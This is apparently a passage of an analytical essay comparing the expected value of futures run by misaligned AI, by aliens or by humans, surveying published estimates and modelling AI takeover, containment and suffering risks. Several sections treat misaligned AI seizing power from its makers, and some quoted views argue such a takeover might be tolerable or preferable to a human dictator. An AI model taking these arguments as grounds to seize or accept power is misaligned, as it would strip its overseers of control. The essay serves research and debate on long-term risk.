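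Cooperation is the most relevant trait that biologists can say much about. The biologist Martin Nowak has described five ways natural selection can produce it, including helping relatives, returning favours and protecting one's reputation. None depends on anything peculiar to primates, and a species that couldn't cooperate would probably never build a spacecraft. The philosopher Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that any species able to colonize space might therefore be more peaceful than we are. Tomasik replied that such a species could also keep order through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty to a group that excludes outsiders.

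Tomasik's reply points to the main weakness in the argument that civilizations capable of cooperation will have good values. Most of the mechanisms that produce cooperation reward kindness only to those who share one's genes, can return a favour or can damage one's reputation. Humans cooperate in groups of millions and still keep animals in factory farms. The value of a settled galaxy may depend mostly on how its rulers treat beings who fit none of these descriptions, such as digital workers.

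In 2021 the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni considered humanity's moral record but reached no firm conclusion. People have extended moral concern from their tribe to other humans and partly to animals. But they have also expanded factory farming enormously and committed genocide, and the anthropologist Richard Wrangham finds humans unique among primates in their degree of planned aggression. Work by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggests that impartial values owe a lot to particular cultures, which would make them more accidental. But DiGiovanni added that those cultures might arise from economic conditions that other species would also encounter.

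Technological civilization may be an accident too. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen drew on Russell Powell's book *Contingency and Convergence* to doubt that evolution tends to produce species that build up technology over generations, as humans do. If he is right, civilizations are rarer, which mainly lowers s. The effect on a could be positive or negative, depending on how many paths lead to technology. The few species that develop it may have a lot in common with us if there is only one narrow path, but hardly anything if there are many improbable ones.

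### Aliens can lose control of their AI too

Arguments from evolution apply to the creatures that evolved. But an alien-run future includes the possibility that, by the time their civilization reaches other galaxies, an AI they built is running it, perhaps against their wishes.

A reader asked Riché whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting other civilizations take over. Riché answered that humanity and alien species are like random draws from the same pool, because each might succeed or fail at aligning its AI. A misaligned AI doesn't come from that pool, because in its case alignment has already failed.

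The average value of aliens therefore depends on how many of them lose control to their AI. Let u be the fraction of alien territory that misaligned AI controls, b the relative value of territory where aliens keep control, and n the relative value of territory where their AI took over. The average is then a = (1 − u)b + u·n. If a third of alien civilizations lose control and all expand equally, evolved values get two thirds of the weight and AI values get one third. The table assumes that aliens who keep control do as well as humans (b = 1), that misaligned AI is worth 0.2 wherever it comes from, and that the alien share is 70%.

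| Alien territory under misaligned AI | Value of a | Averting extinction | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| One third | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Nine tenths | 0.28 | 0.80 | about 0 |

In the last row, containment gains nothing. It mostly replaces Earth's misaligned AI with somebody else's, and 30% of the space goes unused.

Misaligned AIs could control a smaller share of territory than the share of civilizations that lose control of their AI. Riché argues that an AI needs less ability to destroy its makers than to destroy them and survive, partly because AI will probably automate intellectual work before the manual work that keeps its machines running. Some AIs would then destroy their makers but never expand into space. If a third of civilizations lose control and half of those AIs never expand, misaligned AIs run only a fifth of the civilizations that expand.

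On the other hand, an alien AI might be worth less to us than one from Earth. Will Aldred, commenting on Buhler's post, suggested that failed alignment partly undoes what natural and cultural selection did to shape values, leaving them closer to a random draw from all possible values. An AI trained on human writing might still keep some human concepts, as Matthew Barnett expects, but an alien AI would have learned from aliens. If human concepts contribute to m, n should be lower than m.

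Riché's 95% to 99% compares aliens with a mixture of human-directed and AI-run futures from Earth, so the a it implies depends on how likely humanity is to align its AI. Riché's optimistic scenario gives humanity a 50% chance of aligning its AI, and a misaligned AI a 50% chance of expanding. Two thirds of the civilizations that Earth might send out are then aligned, and since Riché counts a misaligned AI as having no value, their average value is 0.67. Aliens who do 95% to 99% as well as that have an a of about 0.63 to 0.66. In Riché's pessimistic scenario, the chance of alignment is 1% and the same steps give an a of about 0.02, so one can fully accept the similarity hypothesis and still think that aliens would do almost nothing worthwhile with the space.

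A further problem for containment is that it only matters if a misaligned AI has already taken over here, which would be evidence that alignment is hard for everyone. Suppose it is equally likely that 10% of civilizations lose control and that 90% do, with the other assumptions as in the table. Before any takeover on Earth, we should expect misaligned AI to control half of alien territory, which makes a 0.6 and the gain from containment 0.22. After a takeover, the 90% case becomes 90% likely, and the expected fraction rises to 82%. That lowers a to about 0.34 and the gain from containment to about 0.04. A pandemic that killed everyone would not be evidence about how hard alignment is, so a would remain 0.6 for extinction from that cause.

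## What numbers have been put on AI-run and alien-run futures, and which comes out better?

Few people have published numbers for how good an AI-run or alien-run future would be, and most of the numbers are quick guesses in blog posts and comment threads. Ryan Greenblatt, who has offered more of them than most, said in 2023 that he had spent about one day thinking about the question. He guessed that the people whose views he would defer to had done less than three years of full-time work on it combined. The numbers therefore deserve little weight as forecasts. They are more useful for showing what people assume, and several of them measure different things.

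### Seven grades of future

The most detailed set of estimates comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment group. In Soares (2022), *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, his colleague Rob Bensinger asked him to sort outcomes into seven grades. A strong utopia achieves at least 95% of the value the future could have had. A weak utopia achieves less but is still wonderful. A "pretty good" future is at least as good as filling the same region of space with lives like that of a fairly happy person today. Two "meh" grades are worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, and they differ in whether the future contains a lot of conscious experience or little to none. The last two grades are dystopias, which are worse than an empty universe.

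Soares gave odds for each grade in four situations. In the first, humans solve every problem of aiming superintelligent AI at what they would ideally want. In the second, they never build superintelligence. In the third, aliens who have solved their own alignment problem arrive tomorrow and use the region for their own goals. In the fourth, humans build a superintelligence that isn't aimed at what they would ideally want. The table shows his odds, with percentages in brackets. "~0" means more than zero but less than 0.5%.

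| Outcome | Humans with aligned superintelligence | Humans without superintelligence | Aliens with aligned superintelligence | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 1 (nearly 100%) | 1 (3%) | 1 (1%) | ~0 |
| Weak utopia | ~0 | 5 (15%) | 1 (1%) | ~0 |
| Pretty good | ~0 | 7 (21%) | 40 (43%) | ~0 |
| Conscious meh | ~0 | 5 (15%) | 20 (22%) | 1 (10%) |
| Unconscious meh | ~0 | 14 (42%) | 25 (27%) | 9 (90%) |
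| Weak dystopia | ~0 | 1 (3%) | 5 (5%) | ~0 |
| Strong dystopia | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

Soares estimates that a future run by aliens has about a 46% chance of being "pretty good" or better. A future run by misaligned AI has almost no chance of being that good, and a 90% chance of containing hardly any conscious experience. He describes all these figures as very rough and unstable.

The second column, for humans without superintelligence, mostly describes aliens and their AI, because Soares thinks such humans would probably lose the region to somebody who did have superintelligence. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens overpower them, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that they keep control. This is why the column shows a 39% chance of "pretty good" or better, slightly worse than for aliens. His figures imply that humans who did keep control would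 reach "pretty good" or better roughly 80% of the time.

### Why Soares rates aliens above misaligned AI

Soares expects little from misaligned AI (the last column) because he thinks that minds built with anything like current machine learning would have less in common with human minds than evolved aliens would. His view doesn't come from loyalty to the human species. He believes that machines can be people, hopes humanity will meet aliens who challenge its ideas of what is good, and wants descendants whose goals would baffle him. He also suspects that sharing the universe with aliens would be better than having all of it to ourselves.

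One reader objected that the first and last columns seem true by definition, since "aligned" means good and "misaligned" means bad. Another mostly accepted this for the first column but not for the last. An AI that missed its makers' wishes might still do something close to what they wanted, or something wildly different, so a 90% chance of an unconscious future is a prediction that doesn't follow from the definition. The definition does exclude the luckiest cases from the last column, because this reader would call an AI that did exactly what humans want without anybody steering it aligned by default.

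The alien column has the opposite bias, because it leaves out every species that lost control of its AI. Soares guesses that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves that way. He bases this on little more than a sense that alignment is "hard but not that hard" and a guess that many species are smarter or better coordinated at our stage than we are. A species with a hive mind, for example, might not need to rush. If misaligned AI ran a third of alien territory and did as badly as Soares expects ours to do, the chance of "pretty good" or better would fall from 46% to about 30%, and the chance of an unconscious future would rise from 27% to 48%.

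Even aliens who keep control might not be conscious. Soares puts the odds at 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced species are conscious rather than few, assuming he hasn't made a huge mistake in his understanding of consciousness. He gives about a one in four chance that he has. To show that great ability doesn't require a mind, he imagines a time machine that performs random actions and then resets the universe unless a chosen result occurs. If that result is a universe full of paperclips, the only history that remains is one in which something makes the paperclips and defends the factories. The machine brings this about without thinking or feeling anything.

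This proves that consciousness isn't logically necessary, but aliens would be evolved animals rather than time machines. Soares has another argument that applies to them. Suppose that what matters morally is silently saying "I sneezed" after sneezing. Humans who do this couldn't infer that a sneezing dog does it too, because the evolutionary reasons that dogs and humans share explain only the sneeze. Similarly, aliens might solve problems and avoid injury for the reasons we do, but lack whatever further process makes us conscious. This is a good reason not to infer consciousness from technology alone, but it doesn't establish how rare the further process is, and Soares's odds rest on his own incomplete model of how human consciousness works.

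His doubts are also hard to fit with his table. They imply at least a 50% chance that few advanced species are conscious, but only 27% of the alien futures in the table are unconscious. Both figures can be right only if unconscious aliens would often fill space with conscious beings. That is possible, since a civilization's aims matter more than its own consciousness, but it needs an argument.

### Turning the grades into a relative value

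Soares's odds give an alien future a 46% chance of being "pretty good" or better, but its average value depends on how much each grade is worth, and the grades differ enormously. If a strong utopia counts as 1, a weak one as 0.5, a pretty good future as 0.1, and "meh" futures and dystopias as 0, the average alien future is worth about 0.06. If a pretty good future counts as only 0.01, the average is about 0.02. Even if it counts as 0.5 and a weak utopia as 0.75, the average is only 0.24.

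The lower figures seem closer to what Soares believes. He suspects, without much confidence, that an alien-run future would be orders of magnitude less valuable than one run by humans who never improved on their present intelligence. He still thinks an alien-run future would be a lot better than an empty universe.

These averages are measured against the best possible future, while relative value is measured against the average human-directed future. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* criticizes Soares for treating utopia as certain once humans can direct superintelligence at their ideal objectives. The essay accepts that utopia may be certain under very strong definitions of alignment, but argues that society would also need the ability and the will to pursue those ideals. Human-directed futures include those where people control a perfectly obedient AI but give it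 mediocre goals.

The assumption about how well humans would do can change the result tenfold. If an alien-run future achieves 6% of what is possible and humans in control achieve nearly all of it, a is about 0.06. If humans achieve only 10% on average, the top of the range in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a is 0.6, which makes the alien future more than half as good as the human one. This higher figure combines Soares's view of aliens with Forethought's view of humans. Soares is clearly more optimistic about humans than that essay is, so 0.06 represents his view better.

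### Greenblatt and Barnett

The best-known percentages come from a 2023 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum between Greenblatt and Matthew Barnett. Barnett suspected that people who fear AI takeover care too much about the human species as such. Greenblatt replied that he cares about how the resources of the far future are used, whoever uses them. He would be reasonably happy to hand the universe to aliens, who he thought would produce 50% to 90% as much value as humans. For AIs that take over, he estimated 10% to 30%. He had low confidence in all of this. The midpoints of his ranges, 0.7 for a and 0.2 for m, are the values used in the more moderate of the worked examples above.

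Greenblatt worried mainly that aliens might be sadistic or lack empathy. He would also be fairly content to leave the universe to dogs made as intelligent as humans, if they kept whatever is essential to being a dog.

Barnett found it bizarre to rank aliens above AIs. He argued that companies train AIs on human data and will presumably try hard to give them good values, whereas nothing in aliens' history pushes them towards values like ours. He compared the ranking to preferring aliens to our own genetically engineered descendants, and suspected a bias in favour of beings that evolved.

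Greenblatt first answered with the selection argument that he was rating only AIs that had seized power. Barnett could therefore be right that a typical AI trained on human data is closer to us than a typical alien, even though an AI that overthrew its makers could be much further away. For example, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover at about 25%. Suppose AIs that take over have a relative value of 0.2, and the AIs in the other 75% of cases would have a value of 0.9 if put in charge. The average over all AIs is then about 0.73, slightly better than Greenblatt's midpoint for aliens.

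Greenblatt's second answer was that aliens are in a position similar to ours, so we should be fine with swapping places. Like Christiano's golden rule, this is mainly a reason to treat aliens generously, not evidence about what they would do with a galaxy. But Greenblatt also gives less weight to those of his values that seem to depend on accidents of how life evolved, so it matters less to him if aliens don't share them. He thought both considerations applied less well to AI.

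The comparison with genetic engineering didn't trouble Greenblatt. He would welcome a slow handover in which humans thought carefully about which slightly smarter beings to trust, and those beings then did the same, but an AI coup would skip that process. Barnett's better point was that aliens might also build AIs and re-engineer themselves. If misaligned AI controlled a third of alien territory and was worth 0.2 there, as Greenblatt estimates for our own, his midpoint for aliens would fall from 0.7 to about 0.53, still well above the figure for our AI.

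Greenblatt asked Barnett for numbers, and Barnett gave these, warning that he hadn't thought about them much:

| What happens | Value to Barnett |
|---|---|
| Aligned AI now | 100% |
| Aligned AI in a century | 50% |
| Unaligned AI now | 15% |
| Unaligned AI in a century | 25% |

After a long argument, Barnett's figure of 15% ended up within Greenblatt's range of 10% to 30%, and Greenblatt had already begun to wonder whether they had only minor quantitative disagreements. But their reasons differed. Another reader asked why a century's delay should halve the value, since it hardly matters on an impartial view of the long run. Barnett explained that he cares about the existence of conscious beings with good lives, but also about the people alive now, their communities and their present values, so much of what he cares about would be gone after a hundred years.

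His figures therefore partly reflect concern for existing people, so they don't give m directly. The ratio is 0.15 for the two outcomes that happen now and 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5, for the two that happen in a century. By his figures, gambling on AI now would be better than waiting a century for certain alignment if AI built now had more than about a 41% chance of being aligned, since 0.41 × 100 + 0.59 × 15 is about 50. For someone who counts only the long-run use of the stars, waiting would be far better.

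The following year, Barnett argued for neutrality, which would put m near 1. He hadn't necessarily changed his mind, because his argument was about what a total utilitarian should think, while the table recorded his own values.

### An overlap of 18% with evolved aliens

Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, reached a lower figure for aliens by estimating how far their values would overlap with ours. ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that helping other civilizations is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will help us. Overlap here means how much we already care whether a randomly chosen civilization gets what it wants, where 0 is not at all and 1 is as much as we care about our own success.

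Finnveden considered two ways that human reflection might turn out:

- With a probability of one third, we end up with fairly simple values, such as a form of utilitarianism in which pleasure is the only good. In that case, a third of evolved civilizations want the same thing.
- With a probability of two thirds, we end up with complex values that depend on many accidents of our evolution. In that case, we value benefits to other evolved civilizations 10% as much as benefits to our own.

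The average is ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 10%, or about 18%. Finnveden called the numbers behind the wider calculation "terrible" and warned that taking an average here is "by no means obvious". Averaging compares amounts of value across two different moral views, as if one unit of simple value were worth one unit of complex value. More than 60% of the total comes from the simple view, even though Finnveden thinks it less likely.

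The 18% leaves out civilizations run by misaligned AI and those that care only about their own neighbourhood. Finnveden doesn't expect AI-run civilizations to be much more numerous than those with evolved values. If there were equal numbers of each, with equal territory, and the AIs' values had no overlap with ours, the average across both would be about 9%.

Greenblatt's range for aliens is several times higher than Finnveden's, partly because they use different standards of comparison. Finnveden asks how well aliens would serve our own values, and human governments wouldn't serve anybody's values perfectly either. In 2024 Greenblatt guessed that human control would lose about a third of the value he would get from controlling the resources himself. If humans achieve two thirds by that standard and aliens achieve 18%, aliens are about 27% as good as humans. That is still well below Greenblatt's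 50%, so the two also disagree about aliens.

### Greenblatt's ranking in 2024

The guess about human control comes from a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong. It began when an alignment researcher complained that people in the field, including the researcher, had thought too little about whether a world with aligned AI would be better by their own values. Greenblatt expected that more than half of the intergalactic resources under human control would be used in the ways that careful and broadly altruistic reflection recommended. He thought people who didn't reflect in this way probably wouldn't care much about using distant galaxies. He guessed that AI control would be worth about one ninth as much as his own control, leaving aside any trade with distant civilizations. Dividing one ninth by the two thirds he guessed for human control gives an m of about 0.17, near the middle of his earlier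 range.

He also thought misaligned AI control was probably somewhat worse than Earth sending out no civilization, because aliens might use the space instead. But he considered it much better than nobody ever making heavy use of the resources. In symbols, s·a is somewhat greater than m, and m is well above zero. His midpoints fit this ranking if aliens would take about half the space, since s·a is then 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and m is 0.2.

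Others in the discussion were more pessimistic about AI. One commenter expected a misaligned AI to fill the universe with some odd pattern that happened to satisfy its aims, leaving few minds of any kind. Another thought that favouring humans works well enough in practice, because any test for a good successor is likely to fail if it is slightly wrong. Neither gave a percentage, but their views suggest a lower m than Greenblatt's.

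### Statements since 2025

More recent writing has added arguments but few new percentages. One exception is Riché's 2025 figure of 95% to 99% for aliens. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt wrote that a takeover would probably make the future "much less good" even if humans survived, but he didn't say how much less.

In early notes for Forethought's essay on the subject, Tom Davidson compared AI takeover with a human dictatorship. He leaned towards preferring the AI, although a selection argument at first seems to favour the human. We know roughly how much human values vary, but AI values could be almost anything, so even if AIs are better on average, the ones bad enough to seize power might be worse than the humans bad enough to do so.

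Davidson disagreed with this emphasis. Almost any agent that cares about results has a reason to want power, so whether it seizes power depends more on its respect for laws and other people's authority than on its final aims. A takeover would then be strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that its aims were bad. This weakens Greenblatt's case for a low m. The humans most likely to seize power may also be unusually selfish, vengeful or cruel.

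One commenter concluded from the same arguments that human takeover would be better in expectation. Another thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because harder alignment makes takeover more likely and the resulting AI worse. This objection is serious because the comparison assumes that a takeover has happened. Still, someone can prefer an AI to a dictator without thinking highly of the AI. If a dictator's future were worth 0.1, an AI's future worth 0.15 would be better.

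In a recent survey, people working on existential risk rated whether different areas should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 to +2 where positive numbers mean more. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Improving futures in which humanity survives averaged +0.51, and preventing humans from using AI to take over averaged +0.78, with 43 of 59 respondents wanting more resources for it. The slight preference for less work on misaligned takeover came almost entirely from people who expect advanced AI to take longer. The ratings don't measure how good respondents think an AI-run future would be, because someone can want fewer resources for a problem simply because others already work on it.

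### Can the estimates share a scale?

The table puts the main estimates side by side. A dash means that the person gave no figure in that statement.

| Who and when | AI-run future | Alien-run future | Compared with | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | about 25% | – | aligned AI | the AI flourishes on its own terms |
| Soares, 2022 | 90% chance of an unconscious future | 46% chance of "pretty good" or better | seven grades of outcome | the aliens aligned their own AI |
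| Greenblatt, 2023 | 10–30% | 50–90% | human control | the AI seized power |
| Barnett, 2023 | 15% now, 25% in a century | – | aligned AI now | existing people and communities count extra |
| Finnveden, 2023 | – | 18% | fully satisfying our own values | excludes AI-run and purely local civilizations |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | about 11% | – | control by Greenblatt himself | leaves trade aside |
| Riché, 2025 | 0 | 95–99% | the average of whatever Earth sends out | civilizations are much alike |
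| Davidson, 2025 | better than the alternative | – | one human who seizes power | the AI also seized power |

Greenblatt's 2023 ranges are already relative values, and his 2024 figure converts to about 17%. Christiano's 25% is nearly a relative value too, provided that human control would usually mean control of aligned AI. Finnveden's figure converts to about 27%, but that conversion relies on Greenblatt's guess about humans.

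The other estimates can't be converted without further assumptions. Converting Soares's odds requires assigning a value to each grade, and Barnett's percentages mix the long run with the interests of people alive today. Davidson compares AI only with a dictator, and Riché's baseline includes Earth's own misaligned AIs.

Soares and Greenblatt each rated alien-run futures above futures run by misaligned AI, for a given amount of space. Riché's figures give the same order, but only because Riché assumes that misaligned AI is worth nothing. Barnett thinks AI is likely to be closer to our values than aliens are, but gave no figure for aliens. This isn't much of a consensus, since Soares and Greenblatt come from the same small research community and both were rating AIs that had already gone wrong. Soares also left out aliens whose own AI had gone wrong.

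Even if aliens would use each galaxy better, they would take only part of the space that an AI would fill. If they would take 64% of it, as Finnveden earlier estimated, the alien-run future is worth more across the whole of Greenblatt's ranges. In the closest case, aliens' use of a galaxy is valued at 50% and an AI's at 30%, which makes the alien-run future worth 0.32 and the AI-run one 0.30. If aliens would take only 27% of the space, a figure adapted from Finnveden's overlap, their future is worth about 0.17, practically the same as the AI-run future on Greenblatt's 2024 numbers. These guesses aren't accurate to two decimal places, so the order could easily be the reverse.

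The gain from averting takeover doesn't depend on whether AI-run or alien-run futures come out better. Greenblatt's range for AI makes the gain 0.7 to 0.9, Christiano's guess makes it about 0.75, and Soares's odds put it close to 1. Barnett's personal figures give 0.85 if AI arrives now and 0.5 if it arrives in a century. Only his later argument about total utilitarianism would bring the gain near zero.

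## What changes if some of these futures would be worse than an empty one?

Most of the estimates so far put AI-run and alien-run futures between 0 (an empty universe) and 1 (a human-directed future), and Soares gave dystopias a low probability in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. But a future with enough suffering would be worse than an empty one, so its relative value would be negative. The formulas still work in that case, though some of the conclusions reverse. The table keeps the alien share at 0.7.

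| Case | Averting takeover, 1 − m | Averting extinction, 1 − s·a | Containment, s·a − m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad aliens, worthless AI (a = −0.2, m = 0) | 1 | 1.14 | −0.14 |
| Decent aliens, bad AI (a = 0.5, m = −0.2) | 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Both bad (a = −0.2, m = −0.2) | 1.2 | 1.14 | 0.06 |

In the first row, extinction is worse than takeover because the AI would shut aliens out, and a region full of paperclips is better than one full of misery. In the second row, takeover is almost twice as bad as extinction because the AI does harm and also keeps out aliens who would have done well. In the third row, containment helps only because the aliens would leave 30% of the space empty.

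The case for containment also no longer depends on aliens existing. If s is 0, the gain from containment is −m, which is positive whenever m is negative. Someone who thinks an AI-run future would merely be poor should still prefer it to an empty universe, but someone who thinks it would be worse than nothing should want to stop the AI's ships even if there are no aliens.

### Where the suffering would come from

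Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that survival doesn't guarantee a utopia, and that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. Both points count against the common tendency to picture the long-run future as either extinction or utopia. Writers on the subject call the worst possibilities suffering risks, or s-risks. Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability.

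Few of the scenarios require anyone to be cruel. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) includes work among the possible sources of suffering. A civilization that runs on the power of whole stars might use vast numbers of programs that learn from reward and punishment, and some of these might resemble the pain systems in animal brains closely enough to suffer. If the programs were useful, a civilization that didn't care about them would have no reason to stop using them. Rohin Shah's doubt about whether a trained AI feels its score as a reward is relevant here too, but it concerns current training methods, and a later civilization might use others.

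An AI's research could also cause suffering. To learn what kinds of aliens it might meet, an AI could simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, and most animals in a realistic simulation would die soon after birth. It might also simulate wars in detail to prepare for real ones. Tomasik therefore argues that even a paperclip maximizer could cause harm. To make paperclips across a galaxy, it would need miners, engineers and scientists, and it might experiment on conscious creatures. Humans could add to the suffering by spreading wildlife to other planets, which some people already consider a duty.

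Deliberate harm would probably be rarer than incidental harm, but it could be far more intense. A mind designed to suffer might suffer orders of magnitude more than a worker whose pain is a side effect, so even a small amount of sadism or revenge could cause more suffering than widespread neglect. In a conflict between powerful civilizations, one side could also threaten what the other cares about and then carry out the threat.

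Suffering might not predominate. In animals, pain may be more intense than pleasure because one injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than any single meal can increase it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), credit this idea to Carl Shulman and note that designers needn't copy the imbalance into digital minds. They also think designers could remove most suffering from digital workers while keeping most of their productivity. If so, even slight concern for the workers could prevent much of their suffering. This favours human control, since many humans have such concern and a misaligned AI might have none, although that concern has not yet ended factory farming.

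### Giving suffering extra weight

How bad these futures are depends partly on how we weigh suffering against happiness. Classical utilitarians weigh them equally. Others give suffering more weight, some hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering, and the strictest view is that only suffering counts.

The usual argument for giving suffering extra weight appeals to what people would be willing to do. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* argues that anyone who wouldn't inflict an experience about as bad as being buried alive in order to create happy people shouldn't set off an expansion that is likely to inflict it many times. In a more formal version, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius compares a world of blissful people with no suffering to a world with an even larger number of people in torment, plus an enormous population whose lives are barely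 worth living. If happiness and suffering simply add up, the second world is better as long as it has enough of the barely good lives, which many people find very hard to accept.

Views that forbid the trade altogether seem to imply that a mediocre world is better than a near-utopia with a minuscule chance of one terrible experience. Anthony DiGiovanni, who defended suffering-focused views in 2021, replied that tiny probabilities produce strange results for symmetric views as well. The reply is fair, but both kinds of view still have a problem.

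A made-up example shows the effect of the weight. A human-directed future contains 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. Two AI-run futures each contain 20 units of happiness, but one contains 2 units of suffering and the other 0.5.

| Weight on suffering | Human-directed | AI-run, more suffering | AI-run, less suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 18 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 200 | −100 | −380 | −80 |

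With a weight of 1 or 10, human control is much better than either AI. With a weight of 200, the human future is itself worse than an empty universe, so we can't use a scale that sets its value at 1 and have to subtract the raw values instead. Averting a takeover by the first AI then gains 280, and averting a takeover by the second loses 20. In the second case, the extra happiness under human control makes up for most of the extra suffering, but not all. At much higher weights, the better civilization is the one that would cause less suffering.

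### Would humans be more humane colonists than aliens?

Tomasik estimated about a 70% chance that human or post-human space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevented, counting suffering alone. His main reason is that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's light, and a civilization that captured most of it could run vastly more minds. Total suffering would therefore rise unless suffering became extremely rare among those minds.

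But if aliens would come anyway, they would fill the space that humans left empty. Tomasik expected aliens to be less compassionate than humans on average. He also saw a reason to fear human colonists more, because humans would tend to simulate minds like their own, and those are the minds most likely to suffer in ways we recognize.

He then worked through an example in which colonization under human values is worth −0.5 and colonization by aliens −1. If P is the chance that aliens colonize space when humans don't, not colonizing has an expected value of −P, so human colonization is less bad when P is above 0.5. But a rogue AI or ruthless competition might take control of Earth's expansion. If the chance of that is Q and the outcome is also worth −1, colonization from Earth is better only when P is above 0.5 + 0.5Q. Tomasik set Q at 0.5, which he suspected was too low, and got a threshold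 of 0.75. He thought a probability that high would be hard to defend, and remained uncertain whether colonization from Earth was good or bad on balance.

Later models of how civilizations spread make the threshold look easier to meet. If we use the alien share as P, Riché's 84% meets it, and human colonization is the lesser evil as long as Q is below 68%. With Finnveden's 64%, Q has to be below 28%. People who reject self-indication and give our copies no weight can still put P below one half, in which case Tomasik's pessimistic answer follows whatever Q is.

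Averting an AI takeover can be good even if the future would be worse than an empty one either way. In Tomasik's basic example, a future shaped by human values is worth −0.5 and one shaped by a rogue AI is worth −1, so averting takeover gains 0.5. He also allowed the rogue AI's harm to vary. If its future were less bad than −0.5, averting takeover would increase suffering. He expected some paperclip maximizers to cause much more suffering than a friendly AI and others to cause less.

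Tomasik expected that someone would colonize space even if others opposed it, and that people worried about suffering would achieve more by bargaining for precautions than by trying to stop colonization.

### Do worse colonizers make human survival good?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic about human colonization. They argue that our descendants may want what we would want after reflection, or things we are indifferent to, but will rarely want exactly what we think is bad. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would want something people don't particularly dislike, and would have no particular dislike of flourishing people. If powerful civilizations mostly get what they aim at, we should expect far more effort to go into making good things than bad ones. The argument is weakest on side effects. Factory farms, for example, exist because people like meat, not because they want animals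 to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this, but think colonization looks negative only on views that give fairly strong priority to avoiding bad things.

They then argue that even pessimists have a reason to prevent extinction, because other colonizers would probably be worse. Suppose a pessimist expects human colonization to create 40 units of good and 60 of bad, for a net value of −20. Aliens would also create 100 units in all, but with half as much good for each unit of bad, so 25 of good and 75 of bad, for a net value of −50. If there is a 50% chance that aliens would colonize space after human extinction, the expected value of extinction is −25, and preventing it gains 5 units. If no aliens would come, preventing extinction would lose 20 units.

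For an optimist, the effect is smaller and can be negative. If humans would create 75 units of good and 25 of bad, for a total of 50, the same steps give a value of 20 for an alien future and 10 for extinction. Preventing extinction then gains 40 instead of 50. The possibility of aliens therefore brings the two people's estimates closer together.

The pessimist's result depends on alien civilizations containing as much that we care about as human ones would. If an alien civilization contained only a fifth as much of both the good and the bad, it would be worth −10, extinction would be worth −5, and preventing extinction would make the outcome worse by 15. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention the possibility that very strange aliens would fill space with things that are neither good nor bad to us.

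DiGiovanni stated the condition for a pessimist more generally. If aliens would take humanity's place with probability p, preventing human extinction is good only if they would be more than 1/p times as bad as humans. That is about 1.6 times as bad if p is 64%, and 1.2 times if p is 84%. DiGiovanni thought the evidence too thin to support a difference that large, since the only civilization we know is our own and its moral record is so mixed. But if p is as high as 84%, the pessimist needs only a modest preference for human colonists.

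There is another possible reason for pessimists to want humans to survive. If the universe already contains suffering, humans might relieve it. The philosopher David Pearce called such efforts "cosmic rescue missions". Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a rough estimate, which they described as wild guesses:

- There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about after more reflection.
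- If so, our descendants spend 25% of their altruistic resources on reducing what is bad there.
- They spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on deliberately harmful ones, and both are equally efficient.

On average, 5% of altruistic resources (20% × 25%) would then go to relieving existing suffering. Altruistic aims would receive about 40 times as much as harmful ones, so our descendants would relieve twice as much suffering as they deliberately caused. DiGiovanni accepted the rest of the estimate but thought this ratio should be 10 to 1 at most, because people who mean well may spread life in ways that create more suffering. At 10 to 1, our descendants would cause twice as much suffering as they relieved. The two amounts are equal at 20 to 1, and nobody can estimate the ratio well enough to say whether it is higher or lower than that.

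A bigger problem is that the estimate counts deliberate harm but omits new suffering created by accident, such as that of digital workers, and Tomasik considers accidental suffering most of the danger. He also doubted that many beings would be rescued. Nobody has found any, most alien life may resemble bacteria or plants, and environmentalists might want to leave inhabited planets alone.

Humans might also learn more and then decide not to colonize space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this possibility little weight, because anyone careful enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have colonized fairly well. Indifferent rulers, who cause most of the expected harm, wouldn't stop. In their model, the option to stop was worth only 0.07 when the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9.

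DiGiovanni proposed putting more effort into preventing the worst futures and less into making sure that there is a future. Even from a suffering-focused point of view, however, DiGiovanni saw strong reasons not to increase the risk of extinction, including cooperation with people who hold other values.

### Does concern for suffering slow colonists down?

Buhler claims that the groups whose values best suit expansion will control the most space. Colonists who want happiness but also want to avoid suffering must first check that their workers, simulations and weapons won't cause terrible harm, while rivals who want only happiness can leave at once. Concern for suffering should therefore become rarer among those who control the most space, whether they come from Earth or elsewhere. If Buhler is right, Brauner and Grosse-Holz have less reason to expect humans to be better colonists than aliens.

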